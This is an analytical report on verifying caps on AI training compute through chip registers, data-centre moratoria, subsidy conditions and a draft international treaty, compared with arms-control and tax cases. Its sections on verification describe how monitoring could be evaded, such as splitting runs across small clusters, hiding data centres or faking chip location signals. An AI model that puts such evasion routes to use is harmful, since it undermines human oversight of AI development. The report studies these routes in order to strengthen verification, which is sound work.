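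The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants to attach conditions to all federal support for data centres, including tax breaks and loans. *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes conditions on electricity costs, pollution, wages and executives' pay. It does not propose a limit on training compute, but its enforcement terms would suit one. Officials would check companies' claims against independent records, such as audited electricity bills, and would not accept a company's own statement as proof of compliance. A company that broke the conditions would automatically have to repay support in proportion to the violation, so a small breach would not put a whole subsidy at risk. The conditions would also apply across a parent company and its subsidiaries, making it harder to hide a violation in a shell company.

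Companies would have to report each data centre's energy use every month. An official could use these reports to estimate how heavily the chips were used, but not to tell whether they were training a model.

The institute comes closer to regulating the research itself in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, which proposes that data centres on federal land be publicly owned, be barred from supporting weapons research or predictive policing, and serve AI research outside the "bigger is better" approach. These conditions would affect research at those sites, but private companies could still train large models elsewhere.

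A training limit attached to subsidies would work only if the subsidies were large. A developer willing to spend $140 million on a single run presumably expects the model to earn more than that, and would turn down a smaller tax break to avoid the limit. AI Now would prefer to repeal federal subsidies for AI companies. That might slow construction, but it would also leave the government with less money to withhold. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 keeps the tax benefits but makes them conditional on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those conditions would not restrain training, because a more efficient data centre can do more training with the same electricity.

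### A ban on building the equipment

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in 2026, would instead ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers and protect communities near the sites. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and end government subsidies for new data centres.

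Under the bill, a site would count as an AI data centre if it developed or ran AI models "at scale". A site with a capacity above 20 megawatts would also count if it had liquid cooling or could supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. An inspector can check the power supply and cooling without knowing what the computers are for, but this equipment test would also catch some scientific supercomputers that have little to do with AI.

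A site's power supply gives a rough idea of how much training it could do. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the thresholds in these laws and proposals compare as follows:

| Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 export rule | 750 | 10.6 years |
| Sanders bill, 20 megawatts | 14,000 | 200 days |
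| Barragán bill, 50 megawatts | 36,000 | 81 days |
| July 2025 permitting order, 100 megawatts | 71,000 | 41 days |
| Order 14110's cluster report | 100,000 | 29 days |

The Barragán bill would require yearly reports to the Environmental Protection Agency on the environmental footprint of large AI data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Newer chips do more computing per watt than the H100, so the times for the three power thresholds will get shorter unless lawmakers lower the limits.

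Construction on this scale is hard to hide, which would make the Sanders moratorium easier to monitor than a limit on training. The Energy Department could also issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and deny future permits to companies that broke the rules, but the bill sets no fine for illegal building. Upgrades would be harder to spot, because a company can replace old chips with faster ones without changing the outside of the building.

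The bill would not stop training in existing data centres. The owner of a 100,000-H100 cluster could complete about 12 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year without building anything new. The halt would therefore limit the growth of training compute more than the amount already in use. It would also stop new data centres meant only for running finished models. Developers could still build abroad, which the bill tries to prevent by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

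Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. In November 2026, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects new bills on data centres and AI safety but thinks divided government makes it uncertain which will become law.

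## Treaty proposals that would cap AI training by registering chips

The Sanders moratorium would let existing data centres continue training AI, and the American and European laws that count training compute do not cap how much is used. Several research groups have studied an international cap on training compute that governments would verify by tracking AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of such a treaty, with notes on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, the research institute that commented on the Commerce Department's draft reporting rule.

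Supporters of these treaties want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which would be far smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it. They fear that it could wipe out humanity, and argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify halting its development, possibly for decades.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

As described earlier, the treaty would use chips as a proxy for training compute, and training compute as a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a "safety case", a developer's argument that its model is safe. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Because they want to stop development before a dangerous model exists, they use compute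 as "an available proxy".

Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity has many other uses and that code and data take up very little space. Large-scale training needs thousands of expensive chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

The errors in the two proxies compound. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models would need a training run above the cap, and that governments could detect 80% of those runs through the register. They would then detect 64% of dangerous models, and even perfect chip tracking could raise this only to 80%. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting AI research to try to cover the rest.

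### What the treaty would ban

The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The cap is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in order 14110, and at the rental price used earlier, a run of that size would cost only about $1.4 million. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and nobody could take them back. The treaty would ban only large amounts of further training.

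Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They set their cap below the level at which they expected danger in 2025, in case better algorithms lowered that level. A numerical cap also leaves less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous" models. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which was easier to apply than a ban on "large" tests would have been.

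For a training run between the two main thresholds, the developer would have to show officials all its code and data. Inspectors at the site would approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could also test the finished model, which would help them learn whether the cap was still low enough. They could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the cap.

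The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, where each would have a veto, and other powerful countries might join later. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Why the register would start at 16 chips

Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Order 14110 required reports only from clusters more than 6,000 times as large. The limit follows from the cap on training. At 16-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. To reach the cap, they would need

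10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, they would need two years. Scher and colleagues use this shorter time. The treaty would count 8-bit operations in full, so a developer could not reduce its reported compute by using less precise arithmetic. Two years is a long wait for one model, but it is possible, and Scher and colleagues call it only "somewhat impractical".

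A lower limit would give more protection but affect more hobbyists and small laboratories. It would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues treat the limit of 16 as a guess that the technical body might have to lower, perhaps to eight.

They also estimated how quickly larger clusters could reach the cap, and planned to register the most powerful ones first:

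| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned time of registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Officials would register clusters of most sizes just before their owners could finish a banned training run that began when the treaty took effect. But the largest data centres could finish such a run in an afternoon, so inspectors would need to be there from the first day. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues apparently expect them to miss that deadline for the smallest ones.

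Someone might try to split a large run among small sites that each stay below the limit. The draft therefore also requires registration if the chips' total memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, even if their computing speed is below the limit.

The register would list the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, so nobody could report chips as scrapped and then repair them. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

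### Finding the chips

Each country would require owners to report their clusters, then compare the reports with sales records from chipmakers and server companies. As with the matched reports on Iraq's imports, inspectors could look into any sale without a matching declaration. Customs records could help with chips that cross borders. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in imports that a region's declared data centres cannot explain. They also suggest having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware.

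New chips should be fairly easy to track because their supply chain is narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. TSMC is based in Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates this plan. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the main nuclear treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

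Chips that left the factory years ago are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 100 clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to reach the cap in 12 days.

Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s from their size, heat and electrical equipment. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A group of 16 H100s draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 American homes, so a satellite would be useless for finding it. Finding clusters of that size would depend mostly on the host country's police and records. These may work well against a company breaking the law, but much less well if the government is hiding the chips.

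The treaty would allow "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, in which a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year. But the executive council would have to approve every inspection unanimously, and the United States and China would both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in a treaty designed mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no country has ever requested one.

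Even without a veto, 20 inspections might not be enough. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the search to 200 buildings, one of which contained a secret data centre, 20 random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. The agencies would need to narrow the search much further to make finding it likely.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to make sure nobody moves them. They could count the chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think they could do immediately if countries let them in. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering timed signals with a secret digital key. This would reduce the need for visits. But someone who extracted the key could fake the location, and today's chips are not secure enough to prevent that. Owners of existing chips might also refuse to install the necessary software.

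### Checking what the chips do

A registered chip might be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four checks: that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there were no undeclared chips. Someone could cheat by getting past only the weakest of these checks.

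In one method, a data centre records every job its chips perform, and inspectors rerun parts of a sample of those jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the record of those jobs is probably accurate. Inspectors then add up the time that the declared jobs took and check whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The idea of rerunning jobs goes back at least to a 2023 paper by Shavit, which much of the later work on verifying AI treaties builds on.

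With such a low cap, inspectors would have to account for chip use with extreme precision. At half of peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million H100-hours a year. If inspectors could account for 99% of those hours, the remaining 876,000 would still be enough for three banned runs. To rule out one run, they would have to account for about 99.7%.

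Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which is easier than detecting violations of the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They warn that sampling may not distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise. Two thousand H100s could complete about ten training runs at the treaty's cap in two months. The methods could therefore work as intended and still miss a treaty violation.

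Limiting the connections between chips might work better. Chips training a model together have to exchange much more data than chips running a finished model. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections enough to make large-scale training impractical while leaving the chips able to serve customers. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing anyone's code. But the approach depends on current training methods, and an algorithm that needed less communication would weaken it.

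If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can check that the chips are off without new technology, but the owner would lose the use of expensive equipment.

### What is ready and what still needs development

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A country could use five by itself, including satellite images, customs records and information from whistleblowers. Three require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reports of unauthorised use, would be built into the chips and may need more research.

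Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying compliance that could back each other up. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these three until engineers solve a long list of problems.

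| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Where chips went | Usable now, but weak on smuggled chips |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now, but not for small sites |
| Visits and cameras | How many chips are present | Usable now if the country agrees |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret sites or false records | Usable now, with uncertain results |
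| Location signals from chips | Whether chips have moved | Needs more secure chips |
| Network devices and power sensors | Whether declared work matches actual use | Needs development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of their work | Needs development and perhaps new chips |

Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose hard assumptions, such as that algorithms would improve quickly and that the rules might have to cover secret military work, so a treaty with easier aims might be ready sooner.

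Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in the data centres until the technology was ready, rather than wait five years for it. They expect secure monitoring features for chips to take another two to five years to develop, and then one or two more to fit to existing chips if officials were already tracking them. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often make up for missing technology. This seems plausible for counting chips or checking that they are switched off, but less convincing for working out what thousands of busy chips are computing, since an inspector standing beside them cannot see that.

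The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks because several share authors. Scher also contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues, and Peter Barnett worked on both the draft treaty and the paper by Wasil and colleagues. More importantly, nobody has tested most of the technical methods against a determined government.

### Chips in return for compliance

The treaty would also include a kind of funding condition, with chips in place of money. Countries that joined could normally buy AI chips and run them under supervision. Sellers would normally have to refuse countries that stayed out. Those countries could still rent chips in a member country, where inspectors would monitor how they used them, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too if they needed more pressure.

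This gives members continuing leverage because AI chips usually last only a few years, and a country that broke the rules would soon need replacements. A country could weaken that leverage by joining, buying chipmaking machines for its own factories and then leaving, so the council would have to approve each sale of such machines unanimously. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice, and then hand over or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

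Access to chips is a strong incentive to comply with the treaty for a country that imports all of its chips. The incentive is weaker for China, which makes some of its own, and for the United States, whose companies design most of the world's supply. Those are the two countries whose compliance matters most, and each would comply mainly because it feared superintelligence or wanted to keep the other from building it.

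Countries could also share AI resources without capping training. Harack and colleagues think countries could verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project today, because members of a joint institution can see how it uses what they contributed. Giving chips to another country is riskier, as the recipient might use them against the giver's interests. Baker and colleagues consider agreements to share access to AI models, under which the recipient might need proof that it was getting the developer's best model.

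Within each country, governments could buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into monitored buildings. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them in secret. These offers might bring in many small clusters that officials would otherwise struggle to find, although an owner planning a banned training run would presumably refuse.

The incentives may fail against a government that expects superintelligence to give it power over all its rivals, because G, the gain from breaking the ban, would far exceed L, the value of the chips it could lose. Scher and colleagues would therefore add sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the equipment. They say these threats are central to the treaty. The threats also make a false alarm much more dangerous, because a government that misjudged the purpose of a data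 centre, as the CIA misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes, might bomb it.

### Better algorithms and more computing after training

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. To have the same effect, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and a single H100 after two and a half. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers could eventually train models as capable as those the treaty was meant to prevent. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years' worth of progress by itself.

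The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep a cap on compute effective.

Chip registration would do little to enforce the research ban. In 2025 Barnett examined how much compute researchers had used to develop the new algorithms in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the advances had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, according to the summary in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. That is less than half the size at which a cluster would have to register, so even a complete and accurate register would miss much of the research that could make it obsolete.

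Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, which makes the finding less damaging than it first appears. Researchers would need more chips to find out which ideas were useful, and a larger cluster would be easier to detect. If they used a registered cluster, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. These reviews would keep people from testing forbidden ideas in the largest known data centres, though not in secret ones.

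A cap on training also does not cover compute used after a model is finished. Some newer models give better answers when they run longer on a problem, so a developer could improve results without another training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would have officials keep testing older models for unexpected improvements. Limiting how people run finished models would require much more intrusive checks, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want a treaty before anyone trains a dangerous model.

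In August 2025 they thought that existing models probably could not speed up the development of superintelligence very much. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), however, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any scientists. Inspectors would have to check how people used old models as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

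Baker and colleagues doubt that a fixed limit on compute could work forever. They think verification could instead give governments time to study the most advanced models and prepare defences before similar abilities spread. This goal is more modest than a halt lasting decades, and even an imperfectly enforced cap could help achieve it.

### Secret sites and the people who know about them

Scher's 2026 paper describes secret data centres as the hardest problem, because most technical checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. It rates whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the best ways to find hidden projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their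 families.

Asylum matters because reporting a government is much more dangerous than reporting a bank. A state could also choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues therefore say that it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, and that it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Automation would make whistleblowing less effective, since a data centre where AI systems do most of the research has fewer people who could report it.

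Inspectors could also interview researchers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. If several left their jobs and disappeared from public life at the same time, that might indicate a secret project. The paper also suggests research into better lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

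Criminal penalties would discourage many people from taking part. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives a speculative estimate that a ban would reduce work on the most advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The reduction would also depend on how seriously governments enforced the ban, since a government running its own secret project would be unlikely to prosecute the people working on it.

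### Secrecy, cost and abuse

Data centres hold trade secrets, customers' private information and sometimes military files, so a government might reasonably fear that foreign inspectors would steal a model's weights or learn how its army uses AI. The draft treaty would bar inspectors from removing storage devices or data from training sites, and would allow less intrusive checks at military sites. But the weakest inspections could then be at the sites that other countries worry about most.

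Scher and Thiergart hope that technology can reduce this conflict. A secure processor attached to an AI chip could compare the contents of its memory with the declared work and send inspectors only the result. Each country would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the device. Baker and colleagues say that one problem engineers still have to solve is how to check the design of such hardware.

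A government could also abuse the monitoring powers, using lists of researchers and access to their work to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. Baker and colleagues would limit this risk by leaving small-scale computing alone, whereas the treaty's low thresholds would bring many more people under supervision. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that a handful of people controlling a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

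They also list economic costs but do not estimate the total. The world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. A government that takes or moves private chips might also have to compensate the owners, as the US Constitution requires when the state takes property.

### The distance from a treaty in 2026

Scher and colleagues say that governments lacked the political will for their plan in 2025. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others.

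In 2026 Scher still described such an agreement as hypothetical, while the leading AI companies were trying to automate their own researchers' work. Some national rules would still help with a register, because governments could check treaty declarations against the customer information that suppliers collect under the November 2026 export controls and Malaysia's planned records of chip imports.

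Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then add secure communication channels between officials and yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems and where their data centres are. Each country would notify the other before a very large training run. For a short time, American companies reported plans for such runs to their own government under Executive Order 14110.

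## When a proxy can be trusted

Nobody has yet enforced a cap on AI training, so the older cases are the best guide to how well a chip register would work. They suggest seven conditions under which a government can rely on a proxy.

### The banned act needs the equipment

A proxy can reveal only the violations that involve it. Suppose Florida's airport staff recognised 90% of the seeding flights from their airports, but half of all seeding flights left from private airfields. The detection rate would be 45%, and better training for airport staff could not raise it above 50%.

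Iraq's missile factories came closest to meeting this condition, because inspectors could watch the stages that critical parts had to pass through. The same inspectors promised much less about biological weapons, which can be made with simple equipment.

A substitute can be worse than the original and still be good enough. A training run that takes a month on a cluster of 100,000 H100s takes most of a year on a tenth as many, and a patient developer might accept that. With funding conditions, the substitute is money from another source. About 90% of the wetland in the prairie pothole states is on farms that receive payments they could lose, but a virologist with a private backer can do without a federal grant.

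### Lawful and banned uses look different

An official monitoring a ban must find the right machine and also be able to tell what its owner is doing with it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this problem has affected arms control and rates 24 military technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It matters because an inspector who looks at something with many uses will see other secrets too.

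Some technologies changed over time and so appear twice, which gives 29 cases:

| Type of technology | Cases | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles and on weapons in orbit |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections for nuclear material |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
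| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group, which includes drones and cyber weapons, a "dead zone". The only agreement in that group is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

Their best example is the long-range missile, which changed groups as it became easier to tell apart from a space rocket. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space rockets, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

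Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead attribute that agreement to better satellites, although Vaynman, writing with Volpe, says satellites had little to do with the change. The dead zone also contains only five cases. Politics can matter as much as technology. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval can make agreements possible.

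The domestic cases fit the basic idea fairly well. An official can see from the air that a farmer has planted crops where there used to be a pond, but an ultrasound scan looks the same whether or not the doctor reveals the fetus's sex.

### Inspection can reveal too much

Closer inspection can make up for equipment that looks innocent, but the inspected party may have good reasons to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a country that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to stop it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the first country has no reason to cheat when

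(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − c

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work if it hasn't succeeded yet. S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying, G is what the new weapons would be worth compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward the country can expect to lose by cheating.

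Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and c is 1. Monitoring then needs at least a 44% chance of catching the banned work. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 40% chance of catching it would show the rival so much about the country's defences that the rival would prefer to attack. No level of inspection can then satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman conclude that some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except the banned work.

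In Iraq, the office that hid the country's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Saddam therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even if there were no weapons in them. American officials took his refusals as evidence of weapons.

The theory explains those refusals well, but Coe and Vaynman also say that the war would have been avoided without this problem. That is doubtful, because UNMOVIC inspected 411 sites in the months before the invasion, which went ahead anyway. Their model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, so it leaves out mistakes like the one about the aluminium tubes.

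Negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections that reveal less. In the 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections. Inspectors at a factory used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

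### The reporter can see the equipment and gains little by hiding it

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) uses the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't approve a company's false accounts. A gatekeeper can do more than a third-party reporter such as a Florida airport, which only has to tell the state what it sees. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can both report an order and refuse to fill it, because they see it before the customer gets anything.

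Tax records provide the best numbers on third-party reporting. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of them chosen at random for a thorough audit. The working-paper version puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income reported by third parties and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so Danes hid only about 2% of their income overall, and nearly nine-tenths of the hidden money came from the self-reported 5%.

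The American figures show a similar gap. According to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, the IRS estimated that the misreporting rate in 2014–2016 was 1% for income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the figures for 2022 contain no newer rates because the agency assumes that compliance has not changed.

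These comparisons probably overstate what a reporting duty can do by itself. Kleven and colleagues assigned audits at random, but not types of income, so people who want to evade tax may choose work that pays in cash. Withholding accounts for part of the American result. The IRS finds compliance is higher with third-party reports and higher still when the payer also withholds the tax.

Employers are unusually good at reporting wages. They know exactly what they paid, and they have little reason to understate it because wages reduce their taxable profit. In most of the other cases, the people who know the most also have a reason to hide it. A doctor knows whether she revealed the sex of a fetus, and the Wuhan institute knew what was in its notebooks. Florida's airports have no stake in cloud seeding, but they can't tell what a spray tank is for.

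A government can punish reporters who miss something, but this has drawbacks. An airport manager who could lose a grant for failing to report one plane might well report every crop-duster. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that penalties on gatekeepers are hard to justify, and make sense only if adding them to the penalties on wrongdoers and their companies deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives.

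### A second source can contradict the report

Third-party tax reports work partly because the tax agency can compare them with the taxpayer's own return. The UN used suppliers' records in a similar way to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme.

The second source has to be independent of the party being monitored. Under Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department could have compared a company's report of its training runs with the same company's report of its clusters, but a company hiding a run could have adjusted both reports to match. A chipmaker's sales records or an electricity bill would have been harder for the company to alter.

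Somebody also has to compare the records. India has sales lists, scan forms and birth records that officials could check against each other, but government auditors found that some offices didn't even read the forms. Auditors who compared the federal weather modification database with state websites found missing activities in four of ten states, without needing a new reporting duty or an inspector.

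### The money is worth more than the violation

A funding condition deters a violation only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Most farmers in the pothole states receive enough in payments for the threat of losing them to matter, but USDA penalises so few violators that the threat should not deter a farmer who knows the odds and cares only about money.

People do seem to respond to the chance of a check. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the Danish study, reports that taxpayers declared more of their own income after a letter threatened them with an audit, and more again if the letter gave a higher chance of one. Those who had already been audited also declared more. This supports deterrence theory, but it should worry an agency that rarely checks, because farmers can also learn from experience that checks are rare.

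Officials must also be willing to carry out the threat. USDA staff worried about their relationships with farmers, and the health department took more than four years to suspend EcoHealth over a late report. NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank, similarly argues that in arms control the US government avoids calling out violations to protect the negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

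The recipient also has to believe that complying will be rewarded. Iraq could have gained a great deal from an end to sanctions, but it had little reason to expect fair treatment from a country that was trying to overthrow its government.

### The link survives once people are judged by it

A proxy may track the banned act closely until people learn that officials are using it. The economist George Baker studied a version of this problem in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). An employer who can't pay for what he wants has to pay for something he can measure. Baker showed that the measure's usefulness depends on whether the things a worker does to improve it also serve the employer's goal, which they may not do even if the measure rises and falls with the goal.

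Suppose that 1,000 companies own AI chips and 100 of them carry out banned training runs. Of those 100, 80 use clusters above a certain size, as do 90 of the 900 lawful companies, so violators own 47% of the 170 large clusters. The government then requires companies to register clusters of that size, and 60 of the violators disappear from the list. Violators now own only 18% of the 110 large clusters still listed. The list doesn't show whether the 60 have given up training, in which case the register has prevented 60 violations, or have split their chips between smaller sites, in which case it has prevented none and covers only 20 of the 100 violators.

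India's scan forms have this weakness, since a doctor can fill them in carefully and still reveal the sex of the fetus. The cameras in Iraq had it too, because work that stopped in front of them could have moved elsewhere. But a farmer who wants to keep his field from looking drained more or less has to leave it wet.

### New technology does not move the act elsewhere

A proxy can also become less reliable without anyone trying to evade it. Parents who choose a blood test because it is earlier and easier than a scan still bypass India's ultrasound register. An older benchtop DNA machine lets a laboratory bypass the companies that screen orders, whatever its reason for using one.

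The faster a technology changes, the more often a government has to update its rules. Ultrasound machines took many years to become small and cheap. The draft AI treaty relies on an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for five years would be more than 200 times too high. The treaty would let officials change its limits quickly, but Congress has rarely acted fast in these cases.

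### The seven cases compared

The marks below are judgements based on the evidence in each case. Where no public money is involved, the money column covers other losses, such as a doctor's licence or a country's trade.

| Case | Act needs the equipment | Uses look different | Reporter sees and tells | Second source | Money outweighs gain | Survives being judged | Technology stays put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
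| Florida weather ban | Not met: balloons, private airfields | Partly: flare racks, not spray tanks | Partly: neutral but poorly informed | Not met: nobody tests a "No" | Partly: binds airports, not seeders | Unknown: no confirmed violations | Partly: drones, new nozzles |
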